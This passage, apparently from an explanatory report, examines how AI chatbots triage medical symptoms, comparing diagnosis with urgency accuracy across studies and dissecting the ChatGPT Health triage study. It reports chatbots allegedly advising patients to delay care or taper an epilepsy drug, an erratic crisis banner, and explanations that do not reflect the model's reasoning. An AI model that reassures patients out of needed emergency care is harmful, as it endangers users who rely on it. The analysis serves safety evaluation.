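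Reassurance from a chatbot can also stop patients from seeking care. Many people with alarming symptoms are already looking for a harmless explanation, a tendency psychologists call normalcy bias, and a plausible reply supplies one. A heart attack can feel like heartburn, but *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in the journal *eClinicalMedicine*, describes chatbots suggesting that heartburn was probably benign without considering the patient's history.

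Surveys suggest that chatbots lead some people to seek care and others to delay or skip it. Gallup estimates that about 14 million American adults have skipped a visit to a health professional because of information or advice from AI. In the same poll, 22% of respondents believed AI had helped them identify a concern sooner (FOX 29, *AI shaping our health care decisions*). *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Alateeq, Alruhaimi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 403 users in Saudi Arabia online and found that 22.3% had postponed seeing a physician because AI reassured them, while 25.3% had sought care because AI advised it. These figures don't measure how many of the skipped visits mattered. Most were probably for minor complaints, for which skipping a visit is a benefit.

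The harm from a missed case also depends on what the person would have done without the chatbot. PBS reports that about four in ten of Gallup's respondents used AI because they wanted help outside normal hours, and about three in ten because they did not want to pay for a visit. Some of them would have stayed at home anyway. For them, a false negative is a missed chance to be persuaded to seek care, but it does not cause the delay.

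### Documented cases

The clearest published case of delay is a near miss. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man in Switzerland who began to have spells of double vision shortly after a procedure to correct his heart rhythm. The specialist who had done the procedure called them harmless after-effects, but told him to see a doctor or go to an emergency department if they came back. When they did, he asked ChatGPT instead. He already suspected a stroke and, by his own account, hoped the answer would save him the trip.

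A patient asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, whether visual disturbances were possible after his procedure. It replied that they were possible and usually passed, and that he should tell his doctor. He stayed at home for about 24 hours, until a third episode made him call an ambulance. Doctors diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief blockage of blood flow to the brain that often precedes a full stroke. He recovered completely and went home after two days.

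The title overstates ChatGPT's role by saying that it caused the delay. The specialist had already reassured the patient, and the patient ignored the instruction to seek help if the symptoms returned. The wording of his question also mattered, because ChatGPT advised urgent care when the physicians asked whether the same symptoms could be a stroke. But a patient who knew to ask about a stroke would have less need of the answer, and this patient asked a milder question even though he suspected one.

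There is also a published case in which a chatbot correctly advised a patient to seek emergency care. *Overcoming Normalcy Bias in Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Ikeda, Oyamada and Hayashi, 2026) describes a man in Japan in his early sixties who had chest discomfort, pain in his lower teeth and a cold sweat. He put it down to dental trouble or tiredness, and the nearby heart clinics were closed that day. He typed his symptoms into a chatbot, which told him to contact the emergency services immediately and gave the same answer when he asked again. His family called an ambulance 11 minutes after the symptoms began. Doctors found a coronary artery 99% blocked and reopened it 115 minutes after onset. Without this advice, he might still have called as the pain went on, but probably not so soon.

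Lawsuits allege worse outcomes, but no court has yet tested their claims. In *Winters v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in July 2026, a Florida pastor alleges that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since retired, advised him to stay at home and limit his movement when he had recurrent dizzy spells. ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, says the chatbot later told him that tenderness in his groin was probably not dangerous. The next day he was in hospital with a pulmonary embolism. According to the complaint, his doctors thought his lack of movement had probably caused it. If the allegations are true, the chatbot contributed to the emergency and then missed it. The complaint also says that early replies told him to consult a professional but later ones stopped doing so. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care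 and that blaming chatbots alone for people's medical decisions oversimplifies the problem.

A second suit is mostly about medication. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the family of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, sued OpenAI in October 2026. She died of a seizure after ChatGPT, according to the suit, coached her on reducing her epilepsy drug. In the allegation closest to triage, reported in the ynet article *Don't Tell the Doctor* (Guetta, 2026), the family alleges that the chatbot told her to continue with the plan even when she had seizures. She had been having seizures almost daily for several years, so it may be hard to establish how much difference the advice made. OpenAI said that newer versions are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention.

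These few cases cannot show how often chatbots delay care, because people sue over catastrophes and doctors write up cases that surprise them. Other cases could go unrecorded, since a patient who stayed at home on a chatbot's advice and died may have told no one about the conversation.

### What over-triage costs

Sending everyone to hospital would also harm patients, because needless visits lengthen the wait for people who need care. *Association between waiting times and short term mortality* (Guttmann et al., 2011) studied patients whom emergency departments in Ontario had seen and sent home. Those who came during shifts when similar patients stayed six hours or more on average had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of dying within a week as those who came when the average was under an hour. Crowded shifts may differ in other ways, but the pattern held for both more and less urgent patients.

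In the 2023 California study, 373,958 patients at level 2 or 3 went home without needing any test or treatment that the ESI counts as a resource, more than six times the number of meaningful under-triage cases. Sax and colleagues suggest that a high triage level may also lead physicians to order more tests. They warn that reducing under-triage may increase over-triage, and vice versa. In the 2025 paper, they add that making sure nobody with a possible brain bleed or torn aorta is under-triaged would overwhelm emergency departments.

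Needless referrals are often harder to identify than these counts suggest. MDLinx's *Is AI sending too many people to the ER?* collects complaints from clinicians on Reddit about patients whom chatbots had sent in, including one with a cat bite. Cat bites, especially on the hand, often become infected and can need antibiotics the same day, so that advice may well have been right.

Frequent false alarms can also lead people to ignore warnings, as has happened with hospital software. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that clinicians dismissed between 49% and 96% of alerts about the drugs they were prescribing. Chatbot users may react similarly, especially if they have already paid for a pointless visit, though this is a guess from a different setting.

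### How many people could this affect?

A rough calculation shows which numbers matter most. Every input in the table is an assumption. The first is based on OpenAI's figure for how many people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. The assumption is that each person describes one problem, although some are asking about diets or insurance.

| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumption: users per week | 300 million | 300 million | 300 million |
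| Assumption: share describing an emergency | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Assumption: share of emergencies missed | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Assumption: share of those missed who would otherwise have sought care at once | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Result: missed emergencies per week | 1,500 | 60,000 | 750,000 |
| Result: patients delayed by the advice per week | 150 | 15,000 | 375,000 |

In the middle column, 300,000 of the 300 million users, or 1 in 1,000, have an emergency. The model misses 20% of these emergencies, or 60,000, and a quarter of the people affected would otherwise have gone for help. The California data give some support for the 1 in 1,000 rate. Nurses there assigned level 1 or 2 to about 963,000 visits over five years in a health system with 4.5 million members, or slightly less than one visit per 1,000 members per week. People who ask a chatbot health questions are probably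 sicker than average, but those with obvious emergencies may call an ambulance instead.

The high estimate of how many patients receive delayed care is 2,500 times the low one, so we cannot use the calculation to determine how many people chatbots harm. Delayed care also does not always cause injury, and many of these patients would recover fully.

The same method can be used to estimate the effect of false alarms. If the model also told 5% of users without an emergency to go to hospital, it would wrongly refer 15 million people a week, and only about one in 63 of all the users it referred would have an emergency. If a tenth of those 15 million went, they would make 1.5 million needless visits a week, more than the 21 California departments handle in a year. Any referral policy has to set, explicitly or implicitly, how many needless visits to accept for each additional emergency caught.

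In the middle column, the model also refers 240,000 emergencies correctly. If 10% of those patients would otherwise have stayed at home, like the man with toothache, the model gets 24,000 people to hospital sooner and delays 15,000. If the share is 5%, it gets only 12,000 there sooner, fewer than the 15,000 it delays.

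## Can a model name the illness and still misjudge its urgency?

Researchers who score both tasks on the same cases usually find that models are better at naming the illness than at judging how soon the patient needs care. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found an especially wide difference. Three physicians wrote ten scenarios that could arise at home, such as a student's sudden, severe headache on a night out, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other physicians, who did not know those answers, listed the illnesses that could explain the symptoms. The study was mainly a trial with members of the public, but the researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to three models and collected 60 replies per scenario from each.

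| Model | Named a relevant illness | Chose the right disposition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average | 94.9% | 56.3% |

Llama 3 ranked first among these models at diagnosis but last at triage, so choosing a model by its diagnostic performance alone would have meant choosing the worst one for triage.

However, the diagnosis was scored much more leniently than the disposition. A reply counted as correct if any illness it named was on the physicians' combined list, with no penalty for wrong suggestions. The disposition had to match exactly on a five-level scale that ran from self-care to calling an ambulance, so a model that advised going to the emergency department when the physicians had chosen an ambulance got no credit. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The study used only ten scenarios, and the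 researchers asked the two questions in separate prompts, so a model did not have to make its advice consistent with the illness it named.

Xu, Zhao and Huang (2025) made the comparison fairer by allowing only one diagnosis. They gave eight models 48 invented cases of fewer than 50 words each, and asked for the most likely illness and one of four levels of urgency: emergency care, care within a day, care within a week, or self-care. OwnYourAI's *Diagnosis and Triage Performance of Contemporary Large Language Models*, a vendor's summary of the study, reports pooled scores of 89.8% for diagnosis and 76.8% for urgency. In 89.1% of answers, the advice was at least as urgent as it should have been. Across 384 answers, this works out to 42 that were not urgent enough and 47 that were too urgent.

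The gap also appears with real patients. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support for triage* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) tested three of Anthropic's Claude models, plus a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could look up research abstracts, on the records of 2,000 emergency department visits. The models named at least one correct diagnosis for 79% to 82% of patients but matched the recorded ESI level for only 58% to 66%. Adding the patient's first vital signs raised ESI accuracy by one to three percentage points and barely changed diagnostic accuracy. No model was good at identifying the most urgent patients, though none confused them with the least urgent.

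Both reference standards in that study have weaknesses. The study treated the ESI levels recorded by hospital staff as correct, including their mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself judged whether a suggested diagnosis matched the one at discharge, and the four clinicians who checked a subset of its judgments agreed with 77% to 90% of them. Triage results do not seem to have changed much with newer models. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models with physicians' ESI levels for 39,375 patients in Thessaloniki, and the best raw agreement was 61.7%.

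### The split inside a single answer

The ChatGPT Health replies that Ramaswamy and colleagues published show that a single reply can get the illness right and the urgency wrong, which average scores cannot reveal. In the ketoacidosis case, the reply that named the illness advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Five replies gave this advice, and at least four of them also warned that the condition could get worse. One told the patient to seek emergency care sooner if persistent vomiting began.

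In another version of the case, the researchers gave symptoms and history but no test results, and all 16 replies recommended the emergency department. Adding blood results that confirmed ketoacidosis therefore made the advice less safe, perhaps because some of the values were normal. One reply described the patient's potassium and creatinine (a measure of kidney function) as "currently okay, which is reassuring". Both can be normal in early ketoacidosis, so normal values don't rule it out.

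The asthma case involved a 36-year-old who had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. The patient could blow out air at 320 litres a minute, against a personal best of 520. Carbon dioxide in the blood was 46 mmHg, slightly above the normal range. People in an asthma attack usually breathe fast and clear more carbon dioxide than normal, so a raised level suggests that the breathing muscles are tiring. Ramaswamy and colleagues read these findings together as a sign of impending respiratory failure.

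ChatGPT Health usually advised this patient, too, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Several replies noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and was not using the neck muscles to breathe. One reply said the attack "doesn't appear immediately life-threatening". Another described the patient's condition as "unstable" and in need of prompt treatment, yet gave the same advice. Clinicians do use speech to judge how severe an attack is, but it should not have outweighed the carbon dioxide level and the poor response to the inhaler.

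These explanations are not a reliable record of how the model reached its answer, because a language model can produce a plausible justification that has little to do with what determined its choice. But the replies do show that a model can give the right diagnosis, and even warn about the danger, while still advising the patient to wait.

### When the history is incomplete

Auger and Scott (2026), in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, measured how missing facts affect a model's advice by varying how much of the patient's history it received. They simulated 1,000 consultations about headache or facial pain, spread evenly across 33 diagnoses. A program set each patient's symptoms according to international diagnostic criteria, and a language model turned them into replies that varied in length, focus and fluency in English. A scripted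 doctor asked about between a fifth and all of 40 clinical features. GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini then read the transcripts.

With full histories, GPT-5.2 included the correct diagnosis in a list of about five in 97.5% of cases, and GPT-5-mini did so in 84.9%. To test triage, Auger and Scott looked at illnesses that threaten life or sight, such as bleeding around the brain, meningitis and giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. They counted advice as unsafe if the model recommended self-management or a routine appointment one to six months later.

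| Unsafe triage of emergencies | Full history | One fifth of the history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.0% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.3% | 54.8% |

The percentages for GPT-5.2 come from 3 of 43 emergencies and 18 of 42, so they are imprecise, but the increase is too large to be chance. The definition of unsafe advice is also lenient, because it accepts a review within 48 hours even for a patient with bleeding around the brain. Across all levels of completeness, GPT-5.2 gave unsafe advice to 23.5% of female emergency patients and 7.3% of male ones.

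The paper's abstract reports the 97.5% diagnostic score alongside the high rates of unsafe triage, but the two results come from different transcripts. With full histories, GPT-5.2 avoided unsafe advice in 93% of emergencies, close to its diagnostic score. With a fifth of the history, diagnosis also got worse, and the models listed bleeding around the brain and meningitis in no more than half of the cases. Some of the unsafe triage therefore probably happened because the illness was missing from the model's list.

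The study's results on lumbar puncture are better evidence that a model can name an illness and still fail to recommend the right action. This test takes fluid from around the spinal cord and can reveal bleeding that a scan has missed. Doctors usually recommend it for a suspected bleed that began between 12 hours and two weeks earlier. When the models had 40% of the history or less, they advised against the test in every such case, even when they had listed a bleed as a possible diagnosis. Lumbar puncture also helps confirm idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain that can destroy sight, and relieves the pressure. The models diagnosed this condition very accurately but never recommended the test for it.

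A clinician with a fifth of a history would ask more questions, but the triage question in this study offered only four levels of care. The questions about tests did allow models to answer that it was inappropriate to decide. GPT-5.2 gave that answer 5.2% of the time with full histories and only 13.8% with a fifth of the information. Hua and colleagues found a similar weakness in CARE-Bench, where asking for more information can be the correct reply. Even when instructed to be safe, the 11 models chose the right response in only 33.5% of exchanges that lacked necessary information, compared with 66.9% of those that had enough.

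### Where the gap narrows or closes

The size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as correct. Sorich, Mangoni and colleagues (2024), in *The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 48 short cases, apparently the same ones that Xu and colleagues used. Each model listed three diagnoses, then judged the urgency with access to that list. The researchers reduced urgency to two categories: urgent (emergency care or a doctor within a day) and non-urgent.

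| Study | Diagnosis counts as correct if | Score | Urgency counts as correct if | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bean and colleagues | Any named illness is relevant | 94.9% | Exact match, five levels | 56.3% |
| Xu and colleagues, from OwnYourAI | The one named illness is right | 89.8% | Exact match, four levels | 76.8% |
| Gaber and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet without vital signs | Any named illness is right | 82.0% | Exact match, ESI | 62.2% |
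| Same model and cases | Any named illness is right | 82.0% | Exact match or one level too urgent | 82.8% |
| Sorich and colleagues | One of three is right | 98.6% | Urgent or non-urgent | 92.4% |
| Same models and cases | The top one is right | 86.8% | Urgent or non-urgent | 92.4% |

In Sorich and colleagues' results, the models were better at triage than at diagnosis if only their first choice of illness counts. Gemini 1.5 Pro put the right illness first in 34 of the 48 cases but judged the urgency correctly in 44. Illnesses that resemble one another may need equally fast care, so a model that confuses two kinds of serious infection can still send the patient to hospital.

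Models had improved on the same cases by 2024. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had included the right illness among its three suggested diagnoses in 88% of them but judged urgency correctly in only 71%. Members of the public with internet access had judged urgency correctly in 74%, and primary care physicians in 91%.

A score with only two categories cannot settle the safety question, however. It counts an emergency patient as correctly triaged if the model sends them to a doctor within a day, so it cannot detect the kind of delay at issue in the ketoacidosis case. Gaber and colleagues use a more useful rule, which allows for excess urgency but still counts every under-triage as an error. Under this rule, the gap between diagnosis and urgency closed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the smaller Claude 3 Haiku reached only 66% to 72% on urgency, against about 79% on diagnosis.

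A model can outperform physicians at diagnosis, even when a patient has just arrived. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced physicians on 76 real patients at a Boston emergency department. The model and the physicians each listed possible diagnoses from the patient's record at three stages. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing their source.

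| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Each score is the share of patients for whom the list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it. The model's lead over the first physician was largest when the patient arrived and the record held the least information. This counts against the idea that models diagnose well only from tidy, complete case summaries. But the physicians, like the model, worked only from text, and at the bedside they would also have seen and heard the patient.

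Brodeur and colleagues did not score urgency, and they acknowledge that emergency decisions often centre on triage and disposition rather than diagnostic accuracy. Their closest measure of safety was how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses each list included in a separate set of teaching cases. o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, included a median of 92% of these diagnoses. This was not significantly better than GPT-4 or the physicians, but with only 18 responses from the model, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

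Another of their experiments suggests that models can also choose actions well. On five cases about a patient's next steps, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources. Five cases is a very small sample, and the questions covered management in general rather than how soon a patient needed care. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that models know nothing about how to act on an illness.

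### Why diagnosis and triage might come apart

Part of the gap between diagnostic and triage accuracy arises because some studies count a diagnosis as correct if it appears anywhere in a list. When Sorich and colleagues counted only the first diagnosis instead of any of three, accuracy fell by about 12 points. On 143 difficult published cases, Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview's list contained the right diagnosis 78.3% of the time, but its first suggestion was right only 52% of the time. This scoring cannot explain the whole gap, because Xu and colleagues allowed only one diagnosis and still found a gap of 13 points. It also cannot explain a reply that names ketoacidosis but advises waiting.

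Models may also not know where a particular panel of physicians draws the line between two levels of urgency. Xu and colleagues tested something close to this. Before asking the models about each case, they showed them the other 47 with the correct answers. According to OwnYourAI's figures, diagnostic accuracy rose by less than 2 percentage points, to 91.7%, while triage accuracy rose by more than 9, to 86.2%. Triage answers that were not urgent enough fell from 42 to 21, and those that were too urgent fell from 47 to 32. The examples probably taught the models more about using the scale than about medicine. They may also have helped with similar cases in the set, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

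Ramaswamy and colleagues emphasise the need to predict how an illness will develop. They separate classic emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis, from evolving ones, in which the patient looks fairly well now but may not for long. DHInsights quotes Ramaswamy as saying that the model struggled where "the danger is not immediately obvious". All 33 of its clear-cut misses came from the two evolving illnesses, asthma and ketoacidosis, but asthma produced 28 of them, so the pattern rests largely on one scenario. The ketoacidosis case without test results required just as much foresight, and the model made no errors on it. In the version with test results, its replies often stated that the illness could progress, so at least in that case the model could describe what might happen but did not give it enough weight in the advice.

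**A shortage of extreme cases in the training data** is conjecture, because none of these studies examined what the models were trained on. Models often perform poorly at the ends of the scale, as Gaber and colleagues found for the most urgent patients. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* reports a similar pattern in earlier models. On a realistic mix of cases, they correctly classified 95.3% of non-emergencies that needed care, 50.0% of emergencies and 6.2% of cases suitable for self-care. But a model that picks a middle level whenever it is unsure would produce the same results, even if extreme cases were common in its training data. Medical writing also covers stroke and meningitis at length, so a shortage of unusual emergencies seems more plausible than a shortage of emergencies in general.

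Gaber and colleagues suggest another cause, that models are bad at applying guidelines based on numbers. This could explain why vital signs helped only a little in their study and why the carbon dioxide result was overlooked in the asthma case. Neither observation tests the idea directly, which would require presenting the same finding once as a number and once in words.

The evidence is better for **inflexible reasoning**, at least as a description of what models do. A clinician who knows less about a patient should usually consider more possibilities. GPT-5.2 listed an average of 5.27 diagnoses with a fifth of the history and 5.28 with all of it, and GPT-5-mini's lists became slightly shorter when information was missing. Mass General Brigham describes a study in which every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the relevant facts, but did consistently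 poorly at earlier reasoning steps. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that models doing triage also tend to fix on the patient's main complaint and make too little use of facts that arrive later.

Auger and Scott think the cause is that models rely on pattern matching. If a transcript does not mention the hallmark of a dangerous illness, the model treats the illness as absent, even if nobody asked about the hallmark. This is a reasonable reading of their results, but they did not test it. A test could compare transcripts in which the patient denies a symptom with otherwise identical ones in which the doctor never asks about it. If the model's advice conveyed equally low urgency in both, the explanation would be much better supported.

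More information does not necessarily fix the problem either. Ma and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 on patients with low back pain, which is occasionally a sign of a serious condition. Structured clinical details generally improved the models' performance, particularly their preliminary diagnoses, but their sensitivity for serious conditions remained too low for the researchers to recommend either model as a stand-alone triage tool.

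A model may also identify an emergency but require too much certainty before advising emergency care. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) develops this explanation, which would fit the ketoacidosis replies.

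## Does the finding that ChatGPT Health missed half of emergencies hold up?

The finding comes from 64 answers about emergencies. In 33 of them, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The count is undisputed, but all 64 answers concern two illnesses, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, and asthma produced 28 of the 33 misses. The result is good evidence that ChatGPT Health handled one worsening asthma attack badly in January 2026, but it does not reliably indicate how often the product would miss emergencies in general. Later work on other models also found that the miss rate can triple when researchers ask about the same cases in a different format.

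### How the test worked

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues, most of them at the Mount Sinai health system in New York, tested it from January 9 to 11 and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Five team members used the ordinary website and opened a new conversation for each question. According to their log, the underlying model was GPT-5-mini, in a version that reasons before it answers.

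The team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and blood tests. The team gave ChatGPT Health 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes and collected 960 answers. The variants changed the patient's race (Black or White) and sex, and included or left out each of two sentences. One sentence was a false reassurance or false alarm, such as a friend's opinion that the problem was nothing serious. The other described an obstacle to care, such as lack of insurance.

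Three physicians who co-wrote the study set the correct triage levels, and they agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90). They accepted only one level for the half of the vignettes that were clear cases, and either of two neighbouring levels for the borderline half.

The prompt required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, explain its advice in at most 150 words, choose exactly one letter from A to D, and state its confidence as a percentage. The last line required a letter even if ChatGPT Health would normally ask questions first. Every prompt opened with a question about what "these results" might mean, although the symptoms-only prompts contained no results.

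### Accuracy by level

The main results cover the 480 answers to clear cases.

| Correct level | Vignettes | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | Not possible | 64.8% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | Not possible |

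These accuracies form an inverted U, high in the middle and low at both ends. Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute this pattern mainly to central-tendency bias, which means choosing middle options too often. The individual cases only partly fit this explanation.

In the least urgent cases, where the right advice was to stay at home, most errors came from vignettes without test results. ChatGPT Health gave the right advice in 65.6% of answers when the message included test results, but in 4.7% when it did not. For example, when a patient with a viral sore throat had a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection that may need antibiotics, all 16 answers were right. Without the test, 13 of 16 answers advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, sometimes so that the patient could be tested. This caution is reasonable when a result is missing, and ChatGPT Health never advised a home-care patient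 to go to an emergency department.

One of the level C scenarios is also evidence against the idea that the model simply favours middle levels. It described Bell's palsy, a usually harmless paralysis of one side of the face that can look like a stroke. The breakdown by specialty in the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* shows that 22 of the 32 answers were too urgent, which at level C means they recommended the emergency department. A model that favoured middle levels would have got this case right. ChatGPT Health seems instead to have responded strongly to facial paralysis, which people associate with stroke.

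### Which emergencies it missed

The four vignettes at level D cover two scenarios, asthma and ketoacidosis, each with and without findings. After the journal's reviewers questioned the small number of emergencies, the team tested four textbook emergencies in the same way.

| Emergency | Missed, with findings | Missed, symptoms only | Missed, total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 28 of 32 |
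| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 32 |
| Anaphylaxis | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 32 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 32 |
| Aortic dissection | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 32 |

The 51.6% miss rate is close to the average of two very different rates, 87.5% for asthma and 15.6% for ketoacidosis. The study would have reported that ChatGPT Health misses almost nine in ten emergencies if both scenarios had been like the asthma one, and about one in six if both had been like the ketoacidosis one.

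Pooling all six illnesses gives 33 misses in 192 answers, or 17%. This isn't the true rate either, because neither figure reflects the mix of emergencies that users bring to a chatbot, which probably nobody outside OpenAI knows. The team also chose the extra four illnesses because they are classic, and tested them on January 27, by which time OpenAI may have changed the model.

Including the textbook cases changes the inverted U, because it raises accuracy at level D from 48.4% to 82.8%, above the figure for level C.

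ChatGPT Health also tended to recommend waiting a day or two (C) for conditions other than asthma. In 12 borderline scenarios, including appendicitis, a suspected clot in the leg and a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain, the physicians accepted either C or D, so neither counts as an error. ChatGPT Health chose C in 72.7% of the 384 answers.

Race and sex had no statistically significant effect on under-triage, but the study was too small to rule out an important one. In the ketoacidosis case with blood results, for example, ChatGPT Health missed the emergency for one of eight White patients and four of eight Black patients. Even if race had no effect, a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time, so it justifies a larger test but is not evidence of bias.

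### Why early emergencies still matter

In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature Medicine* published with the study, one reviewer argued that people in a true emergency are more likely to phone for an ambulance than to consult a chatbot. This is probably right for a patient whose throat is swelling shut, but it makes the perfect score on textbook emergencies less reassuring, because many of those patients would have sought help anyway. People who ask a chatbot whether to go to hospital often can't tell for themselves, and early asthma attacks and early ketoacidosis are easy to underestimate because the patient can still talk and drink. Going to hospital before the patient deteriorates also does the most good in these cases.

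Ramaswamy similarly says in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that clinical judgement often matters most in the less obvious cases. In Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, describes the difficulty as an "element of time".

Two scenarios are too few to show that ChatGPT Health generally misses emergencies that are still developing, and the paper acknowledges that other acute illnesses of this kind remain untested. Early sepsis and slow internal bleeding would be obvious ones to test.

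### The effect of a friend's opinion

Of the four details that the researchers varied, only the remark about the symptoms had a statistically significant effect. In borderline cases, 3.3% of ChatGPT Health's answers without a remark (8 of 240) differed from its answer to the plain version of the vignette, compared with 13.3% of answers with one (32 of 240). Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6), but the raw counts give about 4.5. The larger number comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes, and it does not mean that advice changed almost 12 times as often.

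The abstract attributes the effect to friends and relatives who play symptoms down, and adds that most of the changes were toward less urgent care, which was true of 21 of the 40. Eight of the 40 happened without any remark, and some remarks raised a false alarm instead of giving reassurance. Of the 32 changes that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted.

The study found no such effect in clear cases. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 13.4% of patients whose message contained a remark and 17.9% of those without one, a difference that chance could explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that ambiguous cases leave more room for outside influence. This is plausible, but the two results aren't measured the same way, because the team counted any change of level in borderline cases and only under-triage in clear ones.

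### The suicide-crisis banner

ChatGPT Health can show a banner headed "Help is available", with a link to 988, the American suicide and crisis line. One pair of vignettes described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking an overdose and was asking for help. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only symptoms, but in none when it also included normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

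A reviewer asked for more cases, so the team wrote five more scenarios, bringing the total to seven. Each scenario had a version with findings and a version without, making 14 vignettes. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 answers, and it never appeared for 10 of the 14 vignettes.

The counts are too small to show that the banner appeared more often for patients at lower risk, a pattern Ramaswamy and colleagues call "paradoxically inverted". The banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers to patients who had thought of a method and in 23 of 96 answers to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method. All 23 came from a single scenario. In their response to the reviewers, they wrote that "no systematic relationship emerged" between the banner and the severity of the case. Their finding that the banner is erratic is much better supported, and it is serious because nobody can rely on a safeguard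 that disappears when a user pastes in a normal blood test.

The written advice was more consistent than the banner. All 32 answers to the 27-year-old recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, one of the two urgency levels the physicians accepted.

### What the reviewers and OpenAI objected to

Two of the three reviewers raised substantial objections. One doubted that tidy vignettes written by clinicians resemble what the public types into a chatbot. The other pointed out that only four vignettes had "emergency department now" as the single correct answer. This reviewer also suggested letting the model reply freely and then assigning each reply to a triage level.

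The team defended the fixed format as the only way to separate the effect of a remark or a patient's race from the effect of writing style. It added the textbook emergencies but did not run a free-text test, and the published paper lists the requirement to answer with a letter as a limitation.

In the second round, the reviewer who had asked about the emergencies noted that they covered only two conditions, mostly asthma, and that the model looked better once the textbook cases were included. The reviewer also objected that the 16 variants barely affected the answers, so "the model isn't truly being stress tested 960 times". The objection is correct, because 16 nearly identical versions of one asthma patient amount to one case.

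The submitted title referred to "under-triage in consumer-facing artificial intelligence", which one reviewer thought too general for a test of one product. The published title, changed during the review, names ChatGPT Health and states no result, but the abstract still gives the 52% figure without mentioning that it is based on two illnesses.

ChatGPT Health could do worse or better in real use than in this test, and the data don't show which. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the test was conservative, because real users leave out facts and a model is unlikely to do better with less information. But ChatGPT Health missed their ketoacidosis case only when it had the blood test results. Across all emergencies, adding findings raised under-triage from 46.9% to 56.2%, though this difference was not significant.

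The confidence scores, which a reviewer also asked about, gave no warning of a mistake. Confidence averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, and that small gap seems to reflect differences in difficulty between vignettes. Among answers to the same vignette, higher confidence did not predict a correct answer.

According to Pulse, a publication for British family doctors, OpenAI welcomed the research but said that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The company also said that it continually updates the model. It told Medical Economics that it had built the product for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt. A spokesperson said in Gizmodo that follow-up questions can change the assessment of risk.

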